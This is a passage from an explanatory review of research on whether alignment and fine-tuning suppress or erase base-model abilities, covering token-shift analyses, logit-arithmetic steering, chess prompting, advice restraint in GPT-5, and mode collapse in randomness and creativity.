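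The collapse also differs from the one that Zheng and colleagues found with invented biographies, where early updates on a new task reversed the changes from the old one. In Sheikh's models, the later weight changes were almost perpendicular to those from the reasoning training, so they did not simply undo it. The drilled model also ended far below the base model, which had never had any reasoning training.

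Mixing in old data helped in both studies. When Sheikh replaced 2 of the 32 examples in each batch with the drilled model's original solutions, accuracy was 91.5 percent instead of 59.3 after the stress test on instructions, and 55.8 percent instead of 22.5 after the stress test on puzzles.

Adapters make suppression more likely here than it might be elsewhere. The base weights never changed, so removing the adapter would have restored the base model's reasoning in any case. Training that changes every weight might not preserve that reasoning. When Sheikh merged the adapters and ran the stress test on instructions with all weights free to change, the drilled model fell to 31.8 percent and the once-trained model to 50.0 percent. Sheikh reports no recovery test for either model.

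### A skill the base model lacked

The experiments on competition problems concern a skill the model had before its reasoning training. For contrast, Sheikh taught the same base model to multiply two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. The base model solved 0.2 percent of these problems within that limit, but 75 percent in a small check with a limit of 8,192 tokens, so it mainly lacked a method short enough to fit in 2,048.

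A program generated the worked solutions, and Sheikh again trained a drilled, a once-trained and a fresh-solution model. The table shows each model's accuracy after this training, and after further training on No Robots with either 60 updates at the normal learning rate or the 20-update stress test.

| Model | After learning | After 60 gentler updates | After the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 37.9% | 26.6% | 0.1% |
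| Once-trained | 66.3% | 50.8% | 0.4% |
| Fresh-solution | 58.1% | 38.7% | 0.4% |

Repetition mainly slowed the learning of multiplication. The gentler updates lowered every model's score by 11 to 20 points, and the stress test eliminated the skill in all three, although the same test had left competition mathematics intact in the once-trained and fresh-solution models. The newly taught skill was therefore fragile however the model had learned it. Sheikh reports no attempt to restore the skill with a few updates, so it is unknown whether the models lost it or only stopped showing it.

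Developers usually train reasoning to gain accuracy, but the mathematics experiment produced no gain that could then be lost. Sheikh tried to create one by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, on gpt-oss-120b's solutions, but this lowered accuracy from about 70 percent to between 61 and 65 percent. The fast recovery result therefore covers only reasoning that a model acquired in pretraining, on problems with whole-number answers. It remains untested whether accuracy gained in post-training would return as easily.

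## Aligned assistants compared with their base models token by token

Sheikh judged whether a skill had survived by scoring answers to mathematics problems. Other researchers have compared chat models with their base models at every token of ordinary answers. If the two models nearly always assign the highest probability to the same token, alignment may have changed little, and a regression would more likely be suppression than loss. This comparison, first made on the chat models of 2023, became a main argument for the view that alignment is superficial. Later work confirms that training can change few tokens, but also shows that those few can determine the whole answer.

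### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches the model which formats to use when it interacts with people. On this view, alignment mainly makes a base model choose a helpful reply over the other ways it could continue a question. A fairly small set of examples should therefore be enough, and *LIMA* collected just 1,000 for training a chat model.

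The hypothesis is about where abilities come from. Even if pretraining supplied everything an aligned model knows, alignment may have erased some of what the base model knew. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) supports the hypothesis, but it cites an earlier test in which supervised fine-tuning on one instruction dataset cut a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a reasoning benchmark from 36.9 to 2.8.

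### How the base model ranks the aligned model's words

Lin and colleagues gave an aligned model a question and recorded its answer, taking the most probable token at each step. For each position in the answer, they then gave the base model the question and the preceding tokens, and noted how highly it ranked the aligned model's token. A position is unshifted if the base model ranks that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

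Suppose a user asks which dog breed is the smallest, and the aligned model replies, "Thank you for asking! The smallest breed is the Chihuahua." The ranks below are invented, and each word or punctuation mark counts as one token.

| Token | Rank in the base model | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Thank | 60 | Shifted |
| you | 1 | Unshifted |
| for | 1 | Unshifted |
| asking | 2 | Marginal |
| ! | 1 | Unshifted |
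| The | 3 | Marginal |
| smallest | 1 | Unshifted |
| breed | 1 | Unshifted |
| is | 1 | Unshifted |
| the | 1 | Unshifted |
| Chihuahua | 1 | Unshifted |
| . | 1 | Unshifted |

In this example, 75 percent of positions are unshifted, 17 percent are marginal and 8 percent are shifted. The real averages over 1,000 test questions were similar, at 77.7, 14.5 and 7.8 percent. The shifted share was also low for two models aligned only with supervised fine-tuning.

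Most shifted tokens set the tone or structure of the answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. The models differed most at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the aligned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

In the example, the base model ranks "Chihuahua" first because its context already includes "Thank you for asking! The smallest breed is the". It has the fact and needs only a suitable opening to produce it. Lin and colleagues observed this in a real case, where the base model answered correctly after the words "Thank you for asking! The".

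The comparison reveals less about regressions, because it covers only the words the aligned model wrote. If the aligned model no longer shows an ability, the only sign in its answer may be a wrong word that the base model ranks low. For example, the fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B replied that Facebook had not changed its name, while the base model, given a suitable prompt, correctly named Meta. Lin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the model forget. But the error may depend on a single token, since a model that starts its answer with "No" will tend to stay consistent with it, even if it still has the fact.

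### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

If alignment mainly changes the opening and style of an answer, a good prompt should have much of the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL, with general instructions and three sample questions answered in a chatbot's style. This approach is called in-context alignment because the model picks up the behavior from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

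GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT graded the safety of the answers to 200 harmful requests. The base version of Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a plain prompt and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the chat version's 4.47. With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B slightly outscored their aligned versions.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that such tests mainly cover chat, where cosmetic changes are often enough. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) found that URIAL raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, only from 3.7 to 4.9 percent, while the chat version reached 23.0 percent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics and coding may still require training.

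An aligned model might also leave out useful things that its base model would have included. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, looked for such omissions in Llama 2 7B. For each of 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice, they compared five answers from the base model with one from the chat model. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of it the chat answer covered. Base answers that contained something missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful.

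They also posed 434 contested questions, such as whether a disputed claim is a myth. The base model usually argued for one side, while the chat model more often presented both. The chat model's answers varied less from sample to sample, but each covered more points. This is evidence that alignment did not suppress useful content in open-ended answers. It is weaker evidence about whether the chat model got worse at factual questions, because the contested questions rarely had a single correct answer.

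Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model reproduce the chat model's answers through prompts alone. They measured similarity as the number of distinct words two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. On the open-ended questions, two answers from the chat model had an average similarity of 0.34, and the closest of five answers from the best-prompted base model reached 0.33. On the contested questions, the figures were 0.36 and 0.31.

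However, the best prompts included a summary of the chat model's answer to the question. The comparison also set the base model's best of five attempts against an average for the chat model, which favored the base model. The result shows that a base model can write like an assistant when the prompt supplies the content, but not that it would have chosen the same content unaided.

### Adding and subtracting logits

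Logit arithmetic transfers the effect of alignment from a small model to a large one without training the large one. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call it emulated fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call a nearly identical method proxy-tuning. It takes a large base model, a small base model and the aligned version of the small one, all with the same vocabulary. The new score for each possible next token is

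s = s_large base + (s_small aligned − s_small base)

where each s on the right is the logit from that model. The bracket is the change that alignment made to the small model's score. The softmax formula then turns the sums into probabilities.

Mitchell and colleagues justify this with the RLHF objective, which rewards good answers and penalizes movement away from a reference model. The model that maximizes this objective gives each answer the probability

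π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

so the gap between an aligned model's log probabilities and its base model's is the reward, apart from a scale factor and a term that is the same for every answer. Adding the small models' gap to the large base model's scores therefore approximates training the large model on the same reward. It is only an approximation, because the equation applies to whole answers and the method works one token at a time.

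The next example adapts one from Mitchell and colleagues and uses invented logits. A user asks where Yo-Yo Ma was born, and the answer so far is "Yo-Yo Ma was born in".

| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small aligned | New score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 + (0 − 4) = 1 | 1.7% |
| Paris | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 + (3 − 2) = 5 | 93.6% |
| Beijing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 + (3 − 2) = 2 | 4.7% |

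On its own, the large base model would give the year with 72 percent probability, a correct detail that doesn't answer the question. The small aligned model favors a place but can't identify the right city. Combining the two gives Paris, because the small model favors places and the large model favors Paris among them.

Liu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and its chat version to steer the base version of Llama 2 70B. The table compares the result with the 70B chat model, which Meta had trained directly.

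| Test | Base | Steered base | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| True and informative answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Across five measures, steering closed 88 percent of the gap between the base and chat models, but on GSM8K it closed only 53 percent. The researchers then steered the same base model with a 7B model trained on GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose to 53.9 percent, although the small model scored only 40.6 percent alone. The extra 13 points must have come from the large base model, whose weights had received no mathematical fine-tuning. The base model therefore already had part of this ability, and steering with the general chat model had not been enough to bring it out.

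On TruthfulQA, the steered model gave true answers 92.3 percent of the time, compared with 85.8 percent for the chat model and 60.0 percent for the plain base model. Evasive answers don't explain much of the gap between the steered and chat models, because they were almost equally informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct training damages. If so, alignment training can cause some loss of knowledge, an alignment tax, even on a benchmark where it raises the score.

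Mitchell and colleagues varied the sizes of the base model and the fine-tuned pair separately. A larger base model mainly made answers more factual, and a larger fine-tuned pair mainly made them more helpful, which fits the hypothesis that knowledge comes from pretraining. GPT-4 graded the answers and agreed with human annotators only 61 percent of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked 30 disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right in 77 percent.

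Three 2025 papers extended the method to more kinds of model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* combines predictions for single bytes instead of tokens, so the models don't need a shared vocabulary. This let a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improve Llama 3.1 8B. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to steer Qwen2.5-32B, for a relative gain of 21.5 percent. *ProxyThinker* applied the method to mathematics problems with images, where a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model helped a larger model match a fully trained 32-billion-parameter one. That result used the best of several weights on the added difference; larger weights made the combination behave more like the small model.

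### What a new output layer cannot explain

A language model's last step multiplies its final internal state, h, by an output matrix, W, to get the logits. Chen, Perin and colleagues kept every earlier layer of the base model fixed and trained only a change to this matrix, ΔW, so that the new logits

(W + ΔW)h

gave nearly the same probabilities as the aligned model. The new matrix can make some words more likely than before, but it cannot change how the model combines information from the text. The researchers call whatever it reproduces "superficial knowledge".

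In Llama 2 7B and 13B, the new matrix reproduced all the chat models' improvement on tests of safety and toxicity. It reproduced an average of 78 percent of the improvement on TruthfulQA and 58 percent on GSM8K. In one problem about the cost of pastries, the modified base model set out its working step by step, as the chat model did. But it added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894, while the chat model got the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also changes how a model reasons and uses context.

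Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reject the output layer as the boundary of what is superficial. They measure how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, this is

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

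The program may contain a prompt, training examples or the weights of an adapter. A low value means the model already holds most of what the task requires. The hypothesis is then that pretrained models make many hard tasks achievable with short programs.

The pretrained models tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K with no added program. A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent. Much longer programs barely improved on that. So a little information is enough for good performance, though the best performance may take far more.

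This result is compatible with Chen's, because a small change can still affect every layer of a model. A short prompt changes the activity in every layer, whereas replacing the output matrix changes millions of numbers but affects only the last step.

The same measure could help separate lost from suppressed abilities, by comparing the shortest program that restores a skill with the shortest one that gives it to a model that never had it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the measure only to skills that post-training improves, and their method can only set upper limits on the length of the shortest program, because failing to find a shorter one doesn't prove that none exists.

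Reasoning models also fit the superficial reading less well. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write solutions and measured how often smaller models' most likely next token differed from the one it wrote. For ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter models, the rate fell to about 20 percent early in the solution, then rose to about 30 percent and stayed there. Between an ordinary chat model and its base, the rate fell and stayed low.

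The gap in size could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on similar data agreed with the large one throughout. The models disagreed mostly at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". A word like "wait" can make a model check its work, even though it looks like a matter of style. When the large model wrote only the first few tokens of selected sentences and a weaker model wrote the rest, the pair kept 86 to 100 percent of the large model's performance.

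### Few changed tokens, large effects

The low share of shifted positions in chat models is measured on text that the aligned model has already written. In a 200-token answer with 8 percent of positions shifted, the base model would rank the chosen token below third place at 16 positions. Generating on its own, the base model would probably diverge at the first of these, often the opening word, and write a different text from there, so it would never reach most of the positions where the two models agree.

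Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured how much changing one token can alter a model's answer. They recorded an answer from GPT-3.5, substituted other likely tokens at each position, and had the model finish the answer many times after each substitution. They expected most positions to affect only the wording, but at some positions the substitution changed the outcome. They call the tokens at these positions forking tokens. In one answer, the model was likely to give the correct name, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, after which nearly all continuations ended with the wrong name, Mia Sara. Punctuation marks could also be forking tokens.

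These were forks within a single model. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba tested whether such tokens also explain the difference between a base model and a trained one. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On competition mathematics, next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83 percent of positions for one version and more than 98 percent for the other.

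The researchers then had one model write the solutions and replaced a few of its tokens with the other model's choices. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens gradually raised the base model's accuracy to the trained model's level, while a similarly small number of base-model tokens lowered the trained model's accuracy to the base model's level. Almost all of the gain from training therefore depended on a few token choices. Most of these tokens were already likely under the base model, so training had mainly changed which of the likely continuations the model chose.

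Verma also found that the changes after reinforcement learning were concentrated, with 5 percent of tokens in mathematical text accounting for half of the total change. The changes were largest where the model had been unsure. In *Sparse but Critical*, however, the less restricted training method also overrode some of the base model's confident choices.

Supervised fine-tuning changed many more token positions than reinforcement learning did in *Sparse but Critical*, and *The Imitation Game* (2026) found the same contrast using Lin's three categories. The sparse pattern may therefore not hold for every stage of post-training.

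A large regression can thus result from very few changed tokens, and may then be easy to reverse. Recovery is not guaranteed, however, since opening the reasoning block for Sheikh's drilled model did not restore its accuracy. The swap test from *Sparse but Critical* could be applied to a regression by inserting a few of the base model's tokens into the aligned model's answers. If the score recovers, the aligned model could still do the rest of the task. This test works only if the inserted tokens do not contain the answer, because inserting "Paris" would restore the score even if the aligned model no longer had the fact.

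## Chess in chat models and restraint in GPT-5: what a changed prompt brings back

A few sample answers in the prompt were enough to make base models write like assistants, but adding "Wait" restored only part of the reasoning in Sheikh's drilled model. With OpenAI's closed models, outsiders can try little besides changing the prompt, and two cases show how much that can establish. Chat models that had seemed unable to play chess played much better with different prompts, and GPT-5 gave much less unwanted advice after one extra instruction.

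### Chess from a completion model

In 2023 OpenAI offered two kinds of language model. Chat models took a conversation and replied to the last message, while completion models took any text and continued it. The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was a completion model, but OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions, so it was not a base model.

Slatton (2023) had tried to build a chess program on GPT-4, a chat model. Even with long prompts, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. In September 2023, Slatton reported that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at an Elo rating of about 1800 and never attempted an illegal move. It beat level 4 of Stockfish, a chess engine with adjustable strength, and lost to level 5. Slatton concluded that only the chat models trained with RLHF could not play.

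Elo ratings predict results. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a player rated 1800 should take 99 percent of the points against one rated 1000. *Debunking the Chessboard*, which drew on hundreds of games, put gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at about 1750. It also found illegal moves in 16 percent of games, so Slatton's clean record did not hold up over a larger sample.

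Carlini prompted the model with an unfinished game record. The header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, and the only move listed was "1. e4". The model continued with "e5", a standard reply. For each later move, Carlini sent back the record with the moves played so far. The model only had to continue a document, as it had learned to do in pretraining.

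A game record also helped a chat model. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* compared two prompts on the chat version of GPT-3.5. In ordinary conversation, the model could no longer find a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. The second prompt told it to play as a grandmaster and supplied the full game record before every move. With this prompt, the model usually played legally for 20 to 30 moves, and it checkmated Stockfish's lowest level on move 22. The comparison covers only a handful of games, but it used the same model with both prompts.

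The post estimates the chat model's strength with the better prompt at about 1000. That would put it about 800 points below the completion model, but the two estimates may use different scales. Slatton rated Stockfish level 4 at 1700, while the post rates level 3 at only 1050.

### Getting GPT-4o to play

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight had 13 language models play chess against Stockfish on its lowest setting. Each model received the same query, according to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024). Dataconomy (2024) reported that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won consistently, even after Dynomight made Stockfish stronger, while the chat models gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o did not.

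Dynomight then spent about a week trying other prompts. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that GPT-4o ended up playing almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Two changes helped most:

- Dynomight put three examples in the prompt, each pairing an input with a valid move.
- Dynomight asked the model to repeat all the moves so far before giving the next one.

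Three examples are far too few to teach chess, so they must have helped the model use what it already knew. Repeating the moves may have helped GPT-4o reconstruct the position. The repetition also put an unbroken game record directly before the new move, much as the completion prompt does.

### Which explanations the prompts rule out

*Rauno's Shortform* lists four explanations that Dynomight proposed after the first test. Instruction tuning might destroy an ability that large base models have. OpenAI might have trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess. The models' architectures might differ in a way that matters, or different kinds of training data might compete with one another.

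In the follow-up, GPT-4o had the same weights, architecture and training data under both prompts, so none of these can explain the part of the gap that the better prompt closed. Instruction tuning therefore did not destroy all of GPT-4o's chess ability. It may still have destroyed some of it. Dynomight compared GPT-4o with an older model that OpenAI describes as similar in capability to the GPT-3 generation, and GPT-4o's own base model, which OpenAI has not released, might have played much better than either.

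The amount of chess in the training data probably explains why models from other developers played so badly. According to an OpenAI paper that Willison cites, GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in the standard record format, all between players rated 1800 or higher. At the time of the follow-up, no model from another developer had played chess well.

Dynomight's first test also included the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, the closest available comparison of chess before and after tuning. Both versions played badly, according to Dataconomy. If the base model could not play, there was no chess ability for tuning to remove. But a commenter on Rauno's post pointed out that Dynomight had given the base models an instruction-style prompt, and that a plain game record might have brought out better play. The test might therefore have missed Llama's chess ability.

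Illegal moves could also make a chat model look weaker than it is. Rauno cites tests by Adam Karvonen in which many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came from illegal moves. Dynomight gave OpenAI's models up to ten attempts at a legal move and substituted a random one if all ten failed. The chat models still played badly, so automatic losses for illegal moves don't fully explain their poor results. But the random moves may have weakened their play. A model that has lost track of the pieces will also produce both illegal moves and poor legal ones.

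### GPT-5 and unwanted advice

A program can check chess moves but not whether a reply comforts someone. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* used language models as judges to score 49 models on emotional support. One of its nine scores, advice restraint, runs from 1 to 10. A model scores low if it offers solutions to someone who is clearly venting, and high if it holds advice back or offers it gently after listening. GPT-5.5 played the user in three-turn conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them.

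Advice restraint fell by an average of 2.44 points from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 over 26 scenarios (95 percent confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17). No other step among the 26 the researchers examined from one model to its successor lowered this score by more than 0.5. The average of all nine scores fell by only 0.32, so an overall rating would have hidden the change.

In one scenario, a shop owner's friend had told others about a possible sale of the business. The owner said he didn't need "a huddle script right now". GPT-5 expressed sympathy and then suggested three actions, while GPT-4.1 offered to keep listening. GPT-5 scored 4 and GPT-4.1 scored 9, among the largest differences in the set.

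The researchers then repeated the scenarios with an added instruction to reflect and validate the user's feelings, and not to advise unless asked. GPT-5's score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, above the 8.27 that GPT-4.1 had scored without the instruction. They argue that one instruction could not have restored a lost ability to that level, so GPT-5 must still have the ability and suppress it by default. They hypothesize that this happens because OpenAI trained the model too hard to be helpful.

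### The same instruction for both models

Comparing an instructed GPT-5 with an uninstructed GPT-4.1 favors GPT-5, because the instruction raised the average score of all nine models that received it. The table shows six of the nine.

| Model | Default | With instruction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.13 | 8.33 | 4.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 9.02 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 5.91 | 9.32 | 3.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.53 | 9.63 | 2.10 |
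| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.63 | 9.58 | 0.95 |
| GLM-5 | 8.70 | 9.70 | 1.00 |

The fair comparison is between the two instructed scores, 9.32 for GPT-5 and 9.02 for GPT-4.1. In this run, GPT-5 was 2.36 points behind by default and 0.30 ahead when both models had the instruction. The researchers compared GPT-5 with the instruction to GPT-4.1 without it, which gives GPT-5 a lead of 1.05 points, but 0.75 of that comes from GPT-4.1 not having the instruction. Their conclusion still holds, because GPT-5's deficit disappears in both comparisons. However, both instructed scores are close to the maximum of 10, so any remaining difference would be hard to detect.

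Equal prompting can require different wording. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both follow instructions, so the same sentence is a fair test for them. A base model may do badly with a prompt written for a chat model, as the commenter on Dynomight's test suspected, so each version needs a suitable prompt and the same effort spent on finding it. The chess comparison also has the opposite problem, because examples might have improved gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct too. Prompts that restore variety to a model's answers need the same care.

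The table also shows why GPT-5's gain alone does not establish that its training suppressed anything. GPT-4o gained even more, but its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, had shown less restraint by default than GPT-4o did. No earlier OpenAI model in the study had a high default score that training could have suppressed in GPT-4o. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's gain to a weak starting point, which left more room for improvement. A prompt can thus bring out behavior that a model's predecessors did not show either.

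GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are also separate models, not one model before and after alignment, so they may differ in pretraining data, size and architecture as well as post-training. The researchers tested one possible difference by switching reasoning on and off in 11 models, and found no significant drop in restraint in any of them. But changing the prompt cannot show which of the remaining differences lowered GPT-5's default score.

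The size of the gain depends on the judge. It was 1.67 points when GPT-5.4 graded the conversations instead of Claude, and 1.50 when GLM-5 did. These two judges scored GPT-5's default replies at 8.1 to 8.5, where Claude gave 5.91, so the original fall might also be smaller by their scores. A phrase count, which doesn't rely on a judge, supports the direction of the difference between the models. Phrases typical of unsolicited advice appeared in 34.8 percent of GPT-5's turns and 18.3 percent of GPT-4.1's.

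### When the prompt supplies the judgment

A prompt can give away the answer a test is meant to elicit. Advice restraint is supposed to measure whether a model knows when not to give advice. The researchers chose scenarios in which users signaled that they did not want solutions, but they also instructed the model not to offer any unless asked. GPT-5 could therefore show restraint by following the instruction, without recognizing what the user wanted.

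The result is good evidence that GPT-5 can listen and reflect without giving advice, but weaker evidence that it can tell when to do so. A better test would mix people who want to be heard with people who want practical help but only hint at it. The prompt would include an instruction to work out which kind of support each person wanted, without naming either kind.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) avoids the problem of comparing different models by testing the same models under different prompts. Okumura gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, six scenarios in which an organization's use of generative AI was associated with some outcome, but the evidence did not establish cause and effect. The models withheld causal judgment in 92 to 100 percent of trials when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7 to 18 percent when it asked for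 practical advice. A follow-up asking them to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" raised the rate to between 71 and 100 percent.

Each model could express caution, since it did so in the academic setting. This is suppression by context rather than a regression after training, because Okumura did not compare each model before and after a training stage. The follow-up also pointed the models towards the missing consideration. Caution was the right response in all six scenarios, so a model that expresses doubt whenever someone mentions causes would also do well. Scenarios with sound causal evidence would show whether the models had recovered their judgment or only a habit of hedging.

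### When no prompt works

When a prompt works without giving away the answer, the model already had the ability in its weights and needed no further training to show it. A failed prompt is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, as it was with Sheikh's drilled model. Slatton's detailed prompts failed to get GPT-4 to play chess well in 2023, but this didn't show that chat models had lost the ability. GPT-4o's later success doesn't prove that GPT-4 could have played well, but the earlier failures could not rule it out.

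Small details of format can change how well a model plays. A single space at the end of the prompt made the open models in Dynomight's first test play far worse. Format also mattered in fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that the chat version of GPT-3.5 learned to play much better when the training examples gave the game as one block of moves than when they split the same moves into alternating messages. A reply to that post suggested that the effect might be specific to GPT-3.5, which had probably seen a great deal of chess in the single-block format, or that more fine-tuning would have removed it.

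If the tester had tried only the alternating messages, they would have underestimated the model whether they prompted it or fine-tuned it. Nobody can try every prompt, so even after a failed search, an untried prompt might still work.

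## Randomness and variety of answers

One chess game can show that a model is able to play, but judging the variety of its answers requires asking it the same thing many times. An aligned model may give acceptable answers that are nearly all the same. Researchers call this mode collapse, because the model's probability has concentrated on a few of the many acceptable answers. *PRISM* (2026) describes one practical problem this causes: a model that keeps repeating the same solution during reinforcement learning is unlikely to find a better one. The model may no longer be able to produce the missing answers, or they may only have become improbable.

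### Numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base model Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions. One is Meta's Llama-Instruct, and the other three come from the Tülu 3 recipe. Of those three, one was trained with SFT, one with DPO, and one with the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. Each version comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. All versions of the same size share a base model, so the differences between them come from post-training.

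The researchers asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, with a mild preference for 7. The aligned models strongly preferred 7, which people also favor when they try to be random, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The aligned models' chi-squared scores, which rise as the counts become less even, were roughly ten or more times those of the base models. Alignment seems to have exaggerated a bias the base models already had.

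The result partly reversed when the researchers asked for ten numbers in one reply. Among the 8B models, the base was still the most even, with a chi-squared value of 13.9 against 52.3 or more for the aligned versions. But among the 70B models, all three Tülu versions were more even than the base, at 18.3 to 22.9 against 29.2, because they avoided numbers they had already used. Ten random draws from eleven numbers have no repeats only about once in 650 tries, yet every aligned model produced sequences without repeats more often than any other kind. The base model's sequences most often had three repeats, as random sequences do.

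Being predictable is a disadvantage in some games. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors and hide and seek against a program that knew the probability of each of the model's moves and always countered the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of rounds the 70B models won minus the percentage they lost.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
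| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In rock paper scissors, the aligned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

In a small poetry contest, people compared four-line poems on four topics, with five poems per topic from each of three 70B models: the base, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu version. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one, and it won on overall preference only once. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34 on average) but not with originality (−0.08). Four topics are too few for firm conclusions about poetry, but the correlations suggest that a model trained on such ratings would learn to favor pleasantness over originality.

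### How preferences concentrate probability

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that mode collapse arises because raters favor familiar text even when the alternatives are equally good. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score.

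They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is the real quality of answer y, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. The model that maximizes the RLHF objective then gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The second factor is the same for all equally good answers, so training raises each of their base probabilities to the power γ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

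Suppose a user asks a model to name a fruit, and four answers are equally good. If α is 0.6, close to the 0.57 that Zhang and colleagues estimated, and β is 0.2, then γ is 4.

| Answer | Base probability | To the power 4 | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 40% | 0.0256 | 72.3% |
| Banana | 30% | 0.0081 | 22.9% |
| Mango | 20% | 0.0016 | 4.5% |
| Fig | 10% | 0.0001 | 0.3% |

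No rater disliked figs, but the model now almost never names them. The estimate of α comes from one set of ratings, so the example illustrates the direction of the effect but not its real size. When a question has only one correct answer, the same sharpening would affect the model's confidence in that answer.

In this idealized case, the variety is suppressed rather than lost. The fruits keep their order, and raising the new probabilities to the power 1/4 and rescaling them recovers the old ones. For one-token answers, setting the temperature to 4 does exactly this, because it divides every logit by 4 before the softmax.

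Real models are harder to repair this way. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models and found that a higher temperature also makes a long tail of unsuitable tokens more likely. Each remains unlikely, but together they soon spoil many answers. Discarding the lowest-ranked tokens doesn't solve the problem if suitable and unsuitable tokens are mixed in the ranking.

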